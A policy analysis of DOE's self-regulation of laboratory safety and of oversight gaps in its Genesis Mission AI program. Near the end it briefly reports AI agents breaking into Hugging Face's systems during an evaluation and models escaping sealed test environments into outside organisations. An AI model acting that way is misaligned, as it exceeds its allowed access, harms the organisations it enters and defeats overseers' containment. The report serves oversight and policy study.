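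GAO was right about both items, but DOE had some reason to worry. A regulator that says it will "likely" grant a waiver may change its mind once it has legal responsibility. DOE had also been through an expensive transfer, when the NRC and OSHA took over regulation of two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio. DOE's *Implementation Plan for External Regulation of Non-Defense Science Laboratories* (2002) put the original estimate for that transfer at $60 million and the actual cost at about $336 million. The transition took four years and identified 6,000 cases in which the plants did not comply. Those were huge industrial plants, though, so the transfer was a poor guide to what would happen at Berkeley.

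The agencies also disagreed about the benefits. The NRC found that the sites were already in good condition, which implied that the transition would be cheap but made it harder to argue that the NRC would make them safer. OSHA's results are better evidence of a benefit. OSHA reported that most of the cost of complying with its findings would go toward hazards that DOE's system had already identified but had not gotten fixed, and it expected that an outside regulator would get them fixed sooner.

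### Why DOE withdrew its support

DOE told a House subcommittee in May 1998 that outside regulation would have clear benefits. That September, it promised to submit legislation covering its single-purpose research laboratories. Five months later, a new Secretary, Bill Richardson, told Senate appropriators that there would be no such legislation. He wrote that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits, and that DOE could better spend the money on its other missions.

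In a second letter, on March 31, 1999, Richardson cited DOE's failure to agree with the NRC on how to interpret the pilots. He took no specific position on OSHA in either letter, although OSHA's rules were close to DOE's own and the cost of complying with them was less controversial. His objections to the NRC did not explain why DOE should also keep regulating ordinary workplace hazards, such as ladders and electrical wiring.

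Jones told Congress that the pilots and DOE's earlier experience with the two agencies showed that outside regulation improves safety and accountability and was unlikely to be prohibitively expensive. The three pilots were too short to show any effect on accidents, so they could not establish that outside regulation improves safety. The claim about accountability is easier to defend, since laboratory officials at Berkeley and Oak Ridge saw value in the credibility that an outside regulator would bring.

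### Congress tries again

In October 2001, a congressional conference committee told DOE to plan for the NRC and OSHA to take over regulation of all ten science laboratories in fiscal 2004. According to GAO (2002), the regulators were ready to begin, but DOE officials called the Department's position "neutral" because the Secretary did not have enough information to decide.

DOE's July 2002 plan was more favorable to outside regulation than Richardson's letters, stating that it "may well be the direction that the Department should take". But the plan left out much of what Congress had requested. It proposed another experiment, starting with cost studies at Argonne and the Jefferson accelerator laboratory in Virginia. A House committee called the plan "grossly inadequate" and wrote that it could not rely on DOE for accurate and objective information on the subject.

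GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) then examined what DOE might save. The ten laboratories spent about $145 million on safety and health in fiscal 2002. More than 1,400 people did this work, about 95 percent of them for contractors. The effect of outside regulation depended mostly on how much of its own oversight DOE kept.

| Arrangement | Estimated change in DOE's annual safety costs |
|---|---|
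| DOE holds the licenses and keeps its current oversight | $4.0–5.2 million more |
| Contractors hold the licenses and DOE keeps its current oversight | $0.6–0.9 million less |
| Contractors hold the licenses and DOE relies on ordinary industry practice | $7.6–9.5 million less |
| DOE copies NASA's approach at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory | $41.2 million less |

Together, the NRC and OSHA would have needed another $6.9 million a year, which would have used up most of the savings even in the third case. Only the NASA model offered a large net saving, and that estimate is the weakest of the four. GAO applied the difference in safety staffing between the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Berkeley, about 28 percent, to all ten laboratories, but the NASA laboratory had no accelerator and used little radioactive material. DOE objected that GAO's numbers were not good enough for a decision. GAO conceded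 that the savings would vary by laboratory, but replied that after so many years of study the main obstacle seemed to be "philosophical opposition rather than data limitations".

Congress meanwhile ordered the NRC and OSHA to audit all ten laboratories. OSHA inspectors spent ten days at Argonne in July 2003 and recorded 1,380 instances of apparent violations, including 313 electrical ones, in a draft list (OSHA, 2003). Many were minor, such as a guardrail 35 inches high when the standard required 42. Others could have killed someone, such as a crane's open-sided cab that exposed workers to a fall of about 30 feet and a gap in a railing that could have let a worker fall up to 15 feet onto a boiler. OSHA's *Comprehensive List of Audit Findings* (2003) for the Jefferson laboratory includes a fire extinguisher on the floor and extension cords used in place of permanent wiring.

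OSHA had not formally validated the Argonne findings, and the Argonne total is a count of individual instances, so it cannot be compared directly with the 75 violations at Oak Ridge. But anyone who walked through the buildings could have seen most of the hazards, and DOE's field offices were already supposed to be doing such walkthroughs.

Correcting the worst problems apparently did not cost much. According to the Department of Energy's *Science Laboratories Infrastructure*, DOE had about $5 million for health and safety improvements at the laboratories in fiscal 2005 and nothing the following year. DOE said in its fiscal 2006 request that earlier funding was enough to address the most significant issues the audits had found. However, DOE was judging its own repairs, and the laboratories may have paid for others from their ordinary budgets. The audits still led DOE to fix some hazards, although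 Congress never made the NRC or OSHA the laboratories' regulator.

### The arguments about credibility, cost and responsibility

Supporters of outside regulation argued that people would trust a laboratory more if its regulator did not also own it. The NRC holds licensing meetings in public and lets people challenge its decisions. Contractors would also have one set of rules for DOE and commercial work, which could cut training costs and encourage more companies to bid for laboratory contracts. Belgium, England, France and Switzerland had put their research laboratories under independent regulators. Officials at comparable foreign laboratories, including defense ones, told GAO that they did not see independent regulation as a threat to national security.

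DOE worried that public hearings would invite lawsuits and delays. The NRC warned that its costs would rise by about half if outside parties intervened. Some protections could also have weakened, because DOE's standards were stricter than OSHA's in several areas, most importantly radiation. OSHA would have had to write new national rules before it could enforce DOE's stricter standards.

Duplication was the laboratories' main concern. They generally supported outside regulation, provided that they held the licenses themselves and DOE substantially reduced its own oversight. Without that reduction, they would answer to the NRC, OSHA and DOE at once, and perhaps to state regulators, since Illinois wanted to regulate nuclear safety at the laboratories within its borders. DOE could prevent much of this duplication by withdrawing some of its staff, but it planned to keep its internal oversight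 office, which makes DOE's complaint about too many regulators less convincing.

Dividing responsibility between DOE, as owner, and its contractors was a harder problem. If a contractor held the license, the NRC could penalize it for a defect that only DOE had the money to repair. If DOE held the license, the NRC would regulate the people running the laboratory only indirectly. OSHA might also treat DOE as an employer wherever its staff supervised daily work. The laboratories said they could not move to outside regulation unless DOE continued to cover their liability for nuclear accidents. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory shows that a contractor can hold the licenses for a government laboratory, but it had much less nuclear risk to insure.

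In a speech published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), the speaker argued that moving the ten laboratories to the NRC would bring no substantial safety benefit and probably no measurable savings. The speaker also defended the board's model of oversight without regulation, so the speech was not a neutral assessment.

### The rules since 2006

While Congress was studying outside regulation, it also strengthened DOE's power to regulate itself. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2003 told DOE to write enforceable worker safety rules for its contractors. DOE published the resulting rule, 10 CFR Part 851, in February 2006 in *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program*. DOE can fine a contractor or reduce its fee for a violation, but not both, according to the department's *Worker Safety and Health Program*.

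*Today at Berkeley Lab*, the laboratory's newsletter, told staff that the rule would penalize contractors that failed to meet OSHA's safety regulations. The laboratories therefore follow many of the standards that OSHA would have enforced, but DOE enforces them. The newsletter also warned that any fine would leave less money for research.

DOE has used the rule at the science laboratories. In 2009, it cited two companies over a plastic pipe that exploded at SLAC, the Stanford accelerator laboratory, and cited Brookhaven's contractor over a propane explosion in a well house, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Worker Health & Safety*. It later cited Stanford University for laser and beam incidents at SLAC between 2011 and 2013, according to Lab Manager's *Department of Energy Cites Stanford University for Worker Safety and Health Violations*. These cases show that DOE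 is willing to act after something goes wrong, but they show less about whether it finds hazards beforehand, which the OSHA audits tested.

DOE enforces its nuclear safety rules separately. It reported that in 2003 it imposed $1,305,000 in penalties but waived $522,500 because the law then exempted certain nonprofit contractors. GAO later wrote that, without outside regulation, DOE's internal safety office needed to be more involved in nuclear safety oversight to avoid conflicts of interest.

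A few outside bodies have limited authority at the science laboratories. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates radioactive air emissions and, along with the states, hazardous waste. In 2002, the board's jurisdiction covered a few isolated facilities at Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The NRC licenses particular DOE projects, such as the storage of debris from the Three Mile Island reactor in Idaho, but not the science laboratories as a whole. None of these bodies routinely checks whether researchers at Argonne or Berkeley are working safely.

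## The Genesis Mission and who checks its safety

The science laboratories that DOE chose to keep regulating itself are now central to a federal program to speed up research with AI. President Donald Trump launched the program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on November 24, 2025, and made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out within DOE. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the program.

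### What the executive order sets up

The order requires DOE to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform will connect DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud services to federal scientific data, according to *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). Researchers will use the data to train foundation models, large AI models adaptable to many tasks. The platform will also have AI agents, programs that work through a series of steps toward a goal with limited supervision, to "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows".

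The part of the Genesis Mission that bears most directly on physical safety is its tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". In an autonomous laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the AI system uses the result to choose the next one.

Trump gave DOE a series of deadlines, counted from the date of the order:

| Days | Date | What DOE had to do |
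|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields that include biotechnology and nuclear energy |
| 90 | February 22 | Identify the available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 240 | July 22 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
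| 270 | August 21 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

The final deadline required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if it had the money. DOE had unveiled the platform by the program's first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

### Money, projects and partners after a year

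An executive order cannot provide money or create legal powers, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. Congress had already given DOE $150 million, available through September 2026, for work on "transformational artificial intelligence models", including "self-improving" ones.

Most of the support that DOE now cites comes from elsewhere. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. These totals probably overstate the amount of new work. AIP, which publishes a science policy news service, found that an early round of DOE awards appeared to mix new projects with AI programs the department had already planned. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other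 research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft in November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Congress has not passed a final bill, so DOE is operating at its fiscal 2026 funding level under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, as FedScoop reported.

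The Genesis Mission's first-year portfolio has 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the latest 12 large awards, together worth $159 million. They include a simulation of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes, and a system that would let AI run particle accelerators "autonomously" at several laboratories. These projects are mostly specialized scientific tools, although the department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

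DOE's partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). In May 2026 DOE added Reflection AI, which will supply the laboratories with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)). A wider consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

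### What the order requires on security and safety

The order sets out fairly detailed security requirements. DOE must follow the rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity when it runs the platform. It must impose "uniform and stringent" controls on outside partners who use its data, models or computers, and vet those users to "the highest standards". The partners must also comply with privacy and export-control law.

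The word "safety" does not appear in the order. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires a yearly report to the President, starting within a year of the order, on the platform's capabilities, its links between laboratories, its users, the research results, the partnerships, and any further authority that DOE needs. These topics cover the program's progress, and DOE does not have to report accidents, near misses or AI systems that behaved unexpectedly. The order does not require DOE to send the report to Congress or publish it. It also does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before DOE uses or releases it, and it gives no reviewer outside DOE a role in safety.

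Despite these omissions, DOE's nuclear and worker safety rules cover a Genesis project as they would any other, because the order applies "consistent with applicable law". The July review of robotic laboratories also had to consider the "technical and operational standards needed", which could include safety standards. But Trump restated security rules that would also have applied anyway, so the omission of safety rules suggests that the order's drafters thought much more about theft and espionage than about accidents.

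### Who could ask questions

Three examples show how current law divides responsibility for checking safety: AI software that supports a safety control in a nuclear weapons facility, an AI-directed experiment at a civilian laboratory, and the public release of an open-weight science model. The table lists the main bodies in the executive branch and Congress that could examine at least one of them.

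| Body | Outside DOE? | What it could examine | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE field offices and the Office of Enterprise Assessments | No | The nuclear software and the experiment; a model release if it might break security rules | Answers and corrections from contractors, with fines for some violations |
| The board | Yes | The nuclear software | Information from DOE, but no changes |
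| DOE's Inspector General | Partly | All three | Records |
| GAO | Yes | All three | Agency records, through a court if necessary |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Yes, but it answers to the same President | DOE's own uses of AI | Inventories and compliance plans from DOE |
| Environmental Protection Agency and the states | Yes | Hazardous waste and some emissions | Compliance, within those subjects |
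| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Department of Agriculture | Yes | Experiments with listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registration, inspections and compliance |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes | A model, if its developer agrees | Nothing from an unwilling developer |

The Inspector General and GAO have the broadest authority, because their powers do not depend on the type of facility or hazard. Both can examine how DOE spends money and manages a program. Congressional committees often ask GAO for such reviews and can issue subpoenas of their own. But audits usually come after the important decisions, and neither office can stop an experiment or order DOE to change a model. Both would also need to hire or borrow people who could judge the technical work. An audit of the Genesis Mission may already be under way, since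 both offices often work for months before they publish anything.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets the general rules for how federal agencies use AI. Agencies must list their uses of AI and identify "high-impact" ones, where a failure could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The memorandum also applies to the safety board. DNFSB's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes how a group of the agency's own staff decides which uses are high-impact, assesses them before deployment and blocks any that lack the minimum safeguards. The agency's chief AI officer can suspend a use that causes problems. Large departments such as DOE must also have a formal AI governance board, but DNFSB is too small to need one.

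OMB is outside DOE, but each agency applies most of these rules to itself. If a DOE official decides that an AI tool is not high-impact, the stricter requirements don't apply, much as DOE officials could have narrowed the board's reach in 2018 by giving a building a lower hazard category. The public inventory makes such a decision easier to challenge, but only if DOE lists the tool and describes it well enough for outsiders to understand the risk.

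### AI software for a nuclear safety control

Suppose a contractor wants to use an AI model to read the air-pressure sensors in a plutonium building and adjust the fans that keep contaminated air inside. If the building's safety basis lists the fans as a control, the model would be helping to run a safety control in a defense nuclear facility, so the board would have clear authority to examine it.

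More than 20 years ago, the board described how it would judge ordinary software in that position. DNFSB's *Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software* (2002), or Recommendation 2002-1, covers programs used to estimate the effects of accidents, design controls, and operate equipment. It also covers some databases that managers use to track safety. The board reasoned that a mistake in any of these programs could leave a building with too little protection, even if every pump and filter worked as designed.

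DOE had known about the problem since at least 1989, when its safety office warned that poor quality assurance for technical software could endanger workers and the public. In 1997, a DOE assessment found that only a small fraction of the department's accident analysis programs met industry standards. In January 2000, the board gave DOE 60 days to produce a plan. DOE took more than eight months, and the board found the plan inadequate and asked for another, which DOE never sent. A later effort stalled because DOE's offices disagreed about its aims and funding.

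In September 2002, the board recommended that DOE put people with the right expertise in charge of safety software, choose the programs that analysts should use, and assign an organization to maintain each one. The board also wanted formal quality requirements, with stricter ones for software that was more complex or more important to safety. It asked DOE to identify "evolving areas in software development" that needed more research, which would now include AI.

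The Department of Energy (DOE) responded with its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2002-1* (2003), which the Secretary sent to the board in March. That September, a working paper (Department of Energy, 2003) examined quality standards to help officials revise the safety directives. The work was slow, and DOE was still writing to the board about its commitments in February 2008, according to the list of letters in its *Rec. 2002-1 Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software*.

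DOE eventually added requirements for safety software to its quality assurance order, but it removed them in December 2024, eleven months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Part 830, DOE's main nuclear safety rule, still requires contractors to have a quality assurance program, but in much more general terms. A contractor using a new AI tool therefore has less specific direction from DOE than a contractor using ordinary software had a few years ago.

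#### Applying the 2002 criteria to AI

Many of the board's criteria suit an AI model with little change. Engineers can check whether its input data are accurate, compare its results with known cases, and retest it after every modification. Retesting would be a problem for a model that kept learning while in use, because someone would have to control each update and retest the model afterward.

The board's criterion that engineers should understand "all internal logic states" of the systems that control equipment is much harder to meet. No sequence of inputs, even from a broken component, should be able to put the equipment in a state that nobody had analyzed. This is demanding but possible for a simple industrial controller that follows fixed rules, but nobody knows how to do it for a large neural network, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually.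 Testing can't fully replace that understanding, because serious accidents are rare and there is little data on how a building's sensors would behave in one.

A sensible designer would not let the AI model make the final decision. The model could propose a fan speed, and a simple controller could reject any speed outside fixed limits. The contractor would then mainly have to prove that the controller works. Most useful applications of AI near nuclear hazards could probably follow this pattern, although operators who get good recommendations from a model for years may stop checking them.

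AI used in safety analysis is harder to isolate with a simple barrier. If an AI model helps estimate how much plutonium would escape in a fire, its error could affect which controls the building has. The board's staff already found problems with conventional models at Los Alamos, where analysts passed results from one program to another without calculating the combined error.

The laboratories are moving in this direction. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have said they expect AI to help with such analysis where the hazards permit. A week after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, NNSA asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", according to AIP. A Pacific Northwest laboratory presentation from October 2024, published by EFCOG, a group of DOE's contractors, promoted AI as a way to notice safety trends sooner. It sensibly advised checking the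 findings against traditional methods, which is roughly what the board would have asked for.

#### What the board could do

The board could ask for the model's test results, visit the building, interview the engineers and publish its conclusions. Without a quorum, its strongest step would be a reporting requirement, which DOE might leave unanswered, as it has others.

DOE might also argue that a model built at Argonne, or by a company, is outside the board's jurisdiction because its developer does not run a defense nuclear facility. NNSA has used a similar argument to justify redacting reports about Nevada. The argument would be weak here too, since the board could hardly evaluate the control without knowing how the developer had tested its software, but the board has already had to wait for months in 2026 because of weak arguments.

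Expertise is another obstacle. In September 2025, the board had no dedicated AI staff. It was not using AI in any way that it had to report to OMB, according to DNFSB's *AI Use Case Annual Inventory* (2025). In January 2026 it adopted its first AI rules, DNFSB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which require qualified staff to check any AI output before the board relies on it. Those rules apply only to the board's own staff, contractors and systems. The board does not appear to have published a letter or technical report about AI in the facilities it oversees. The law gives the board authority over this kind of AI software, but there is no public sign that it has used that authority.

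### An AI-directed experiment at a civilian laboratory

The Pacific Northwest laboratory in Washington State already has equipment for this kind of work. Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited shortly after the launch to announce an "autonomous-capable" platform for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen, which he said would support the Genesis Mission. Most such microbes are harmless, and a robot may well handle them more consistently than a tired researcher.

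DOE itself regulates most of the hazards. Its worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, applies whether a person or an AI model planned the experiment. The board has no authority over ordinary civilian research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and OSHA do not regulate the laboratory's work as a whole, because DOE and Congress never completed the transfer to outside regulation that they considered in the 1990s and early 2000s. For general worker safety, no outside regulator has the legal authority to inspect the robot and require the laboratory to fix it.

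Outside bodies do have some power over biological hazards. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it works with pathogens or toxins on the federal "select agent" list, and those agencies can inspect it. For work with engineered microbes that aren't on the list, the main check is usually the laboratory's own biosafety committee, which normally has a few outside members.

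When the Genesis Mission began, the federal government had not finished updating its policies on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025, Trump had ordered the White House science office to replace a withdrawn policy on such research, revise the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and develop a strategy for research that the government does not fund. By that December, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture had stopped funding some of the riskiest experiments, but several other updates were unfinished, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. They argued that the Genesis Mission made it more important to finish the rules and explain how they apply when AI speeds up the research.

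AI makes this kind of review harder. A biosafety committee usually approves a particular experiment, or a narrow range of them, after reading the researchers' plan. An AI system may run hundreds of variations and choose each one based on the last, so nobody can describe the whole series in advance. The committee could instead approve a list of organisms, genes and conditions, and the laboratory could restrict the robot to that list. This would probably be safer than relying on the model to follow written instructions, but it would work only if someone turned the committee's decision into physical or software limits and the laboratory went back to the committee before loosening them.

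An AI system that runs a particle accelerator would have even fewer outside reviewers. Biosafety rules would not apply, and the Environmental Protection Agency would look mainly at any radioactive air emissions. DOE's own staff would judge whether the shielding, alarms and automatic shutdowns still protect people when software chooses the settings. Accelerators already have automatic shutdowns that don't depend on the operator's judgment, so replacing the operator may have little effect on safety as long as the AI cannot override them.

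### The release of an open-weight science model

In the summer of 2026, DOE and the company Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model that is supposed to carry out long scientific computing tasks. Arcee will find the computing power and train, evaluate and release the model, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). DOE scientists will supply data, help design the evaluations and validate the results. By early December, there was no sign that Arcee had released the model.

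Its first subjects are modernizing old computer code, analyzing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy. None of these suggests an unusually dangerous model. But Genesis-Science-1 is the first of a planned series, and the Department of Energy (2026) lists biology among the fields the open models should serve. A model that helps a researcher design a useful enzyme may also help someone make a toxin, depending on what it has learned.

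The safeguards that the Department of Energy (DOE) describes in *About Genesis-Science-1* are good ones for work inside a laboratory. The model runs its tools in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can affect. The system records the model's actions, people approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resources, and the model does not get "blanket access to DOE systems". But these protections are part of the system around the model, so a person who downloads the weights can run them without the sandbox, the records or the human approval. That person can also train the model further to remove any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. DOE acknowledges part of this, saying that open weights do not remove the need for such controls and that the institution using the model must provide them.

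A developer also can't recall an open-weight model. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month after release, Arcee can withdraw its own copy but not the thousands of copies other people may have made. The best time for outside review is therefore before release, when it can still change the decision to release the model.

DOE and its partners review what goes into the model. Data from the laboratories must pass DOE's release review, and the Department of Energy (2026) describes five "gates" for contributions: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. Reviewers could consider safety at several gates, but none is dedicated to it. The gates also assess contributions individually, and a model trained on harmless documents can gain abilities that no single document would give it. Reviewing the documents therefore cannot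 replace testing the finished model.

CAISI is the obvious outside body to test Genesis-Science-1. The Commerce Department created it in 2025 from its AI Safety Institute to work with companies, by agreement, on testing models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was not set up as a licensing authority, and no other outside federal agency has general authority to approve or block such a release. Neither DOE nor Arcee mentions CAISI or any other outside evaluator in their announcements of the model. They may still arrange a voluntary test, since companies often do not announce one until a model is ready.

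The other bodies have only partial roles. OMB's memorandum covers agencies' own use of AI, so it applies more clearly to Genesis-Science-1 running on DOE's computers than to a private individual running a copy at home. The Inspector General and GAO could ask DOE how it decided that release was safe, but their access to Arcee's own test results might depend on the company's agreement with DOE, especially as Arcee is supplying the computing power. Federal rules also apply to a laboratory that uses the model in federally funded research, but Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that it is unclear how those rules would reach private scientists who combine federal models or data with their own laboratory work. DOE is making the model open partly for those scientists.

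### DOE's case for its own controls

DOE has not published a full defense of relying on internal checks for AI, but its documents and Gil's remarks contain most of the argument. The central argument is that DOE's existing safety rules are based on the hazard, and plutonium or a pathogen is no more dangerous when an AI model plans the work. A laboratory that follows the usual rules on containment, training and emergency shutdown will prevent many accidents, whatever their cause. DOE also knows its own equipment better than any outside AI specialist.

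The Department of Energy (DOE) has begun to add controls specific to AI. The Genesis models team creates open tools and benchmarks to test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety, according to a DOE fact sheet. Models and agents go into a secure catalog with documents that describe them, so researchers can trace what they are using. In October 2026, DOE published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance that covers AI safety, monitoring agents and controlling data. A researcher can ask an AI coding tool to check a program for safety problems, and the tool will draw on this guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

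This work is useful, and DOE has published the guidance, so outside experts can find mistakes in it. The argument about hazards is also strong for familiar equipment. A robot arm needs a guard and an emergency stop whether or not AI directs it, and DOE's inspectors know how to check both.

The argument is weaker where AI changes the work so much that the old approval no longer describes it. The biosafety committee that cannot know which experiments it is approving has this problem, and so does an engineer who must certify a controller without understanding its internal states. The argument fails completely for a released model, because DOE's containment and training rules do not apply when someone else runs the weights on their own computer.

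DOE's new controls also come largely from the people building the technology. ModCon, a consortium of DOE laboratories, companies and universities, produced the guidance package. The Department of Energy (2026) lists a "self-improving models harness" and "safety, security, assurance" among ModCon's products. It makes sense for developers to build in safety from the start, and they will often be the first to see a problem. But they also have a schedule to meet, so someone without that schedule should check their conclusions. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which runs no research program, could do this, but it also reports to the Secretary, whom Trump made responsible for the Genesis Mission.

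The guidance package is also optional, so researchers can adapt it or ignore it. An AI tool's favorable review of a program is weak evidence that the program is safe, particularly if a similar tool wrote the program. DOE's benchmarks could be more demanding, but their value will depend on what happens when a model does badly. DOE's descriptions of Genesis-Science-1 don't specify a score that would stop its release or name an official who could block it.

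Gil has said that achievements in fields such as fusion and quantum computing will change the minds of critics of rapid AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast. They may, but a successful fusion experiment would mostly show that the technology is useful, and would give little evidence of whether a laboratory had kept its AI system within safe limits. Critics would still need to see the test results and incident records to judge that, and the order does not require DOE to publish either.

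## Proposals for outside oversight of AI work at the laboratories

In 2026, two of the largest private AI developers began letting outsiders examine the kind of test results and incident records that the Genesis order does not require DOE to publish. There is no sign of a similar arrangement at the national laboratories. Most proposals that would affect the Genesis Mission concern its goals, its funding or the companies that supply its models.

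### Proposals for the mission itself

Sokhansanj and Arnold, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, treat the mission as a chance to modernize federal rules on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would do much of this work, because it already had orders to rewrite the biosafety rules and is supposed to coordinate the mission across agencies. The office is outside DOE, but it is part of the White House, which launched the mission. It also writes policy and does not inspect laboratories.

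The commentary raises the possibility of legislation but does not propose an independent reviewer. It is mostly about who may use powerful models and data, and for what. Better answers would make the platform harder to misuse but would not give anyone outside DOE the right to check whether an AI system is running a particle accelerator safely.

The spending bills before Congress will determine how much DOE can do. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, urges Congress to make DOE state concrete goals for the mission and then to support it. Such goals would help Congress judge whether the money had produced results, but a project can meet every scientific goal and still injure someone. Congress could also attach safety conditions to the money. DOE did not follow Congress's 2019 instruction to collaborate with the board on Order 140.1, so a condition would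 probably work better if it specified what DOE must report, to whom and by when.

*Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, describes an earlier bill that would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and required it to evaluate AI risks. The bill applied mainly to the government, so it would have covered the laboratories, but DOE would have evaluated the risks through its own program. Congress never passed the bill.

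### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much more forceful program in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have DOE test advanced AI systems for dangers such as escaping human control, deceiving their operators or helping a foreign adversary build weapons. Developers would have to take part and supply their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a system without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

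Under the bill, a developer would have to join the program and supply what DOE asked for, but could then deploy its system even if the tests went badly. DOE would give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, drawing on the test results, and update the plan every year. The bill does not require DOE to publish any of this, and much of the testing would be classified.

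The bill would also not cover most AI systems that DOE builds. It applies to a "person" who develops a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law excludes the federal government, so DOE itself would probably be exempt. The contractors that run the laboratories could be covered, but perhaps not for a tool that never leaves the laboratory. A company that released an open-weight model would meet this part of the definition, because the bill counts such a release as deployment.

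However, the bill covers only systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. Many specialized scientific models are smaller than that. The bill would therefore more likely cover the general-purpose models that companies lend to the laboratories than the models DOE builds itself.

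LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### DOE as builder and judge

If a later Congress revived the idea, DOE would have a conflict of interest. It would be running a program to advance what it calls "Super Intelligence" for science while having to tell Congress whether AI was approaching superintelligence and escaping human control. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, DOE's NNSA and the Defense Department also plan to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapons components.

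DOE would also be testing the models of its own partners, since several leading AI developers supply the mission with computing and models. Gil told FedScoop that partnerships were important because "there's no doubt we're limited". If DOE gave a partner's model a bad report, it could lose a tool its scientists use and offend a company it relies on.

There is still a good argument for giving DOE some of the work. Only people with classified knowledge can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, and DOE employs many of them. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the 17 laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. This is a reason to use DOE's experts, but not to give the department the final decision on its own models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for independent third-party assessments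 only "to the extent feasible", and DOE would decide what was feasible.

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before, though the bill does not mention it. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation of commercial plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons sites went to the agency that later became part of DOE, which is why DOE still regulates itself there.

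### What private developers have accepted

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had entered outside organizations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

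Anthropic initially gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

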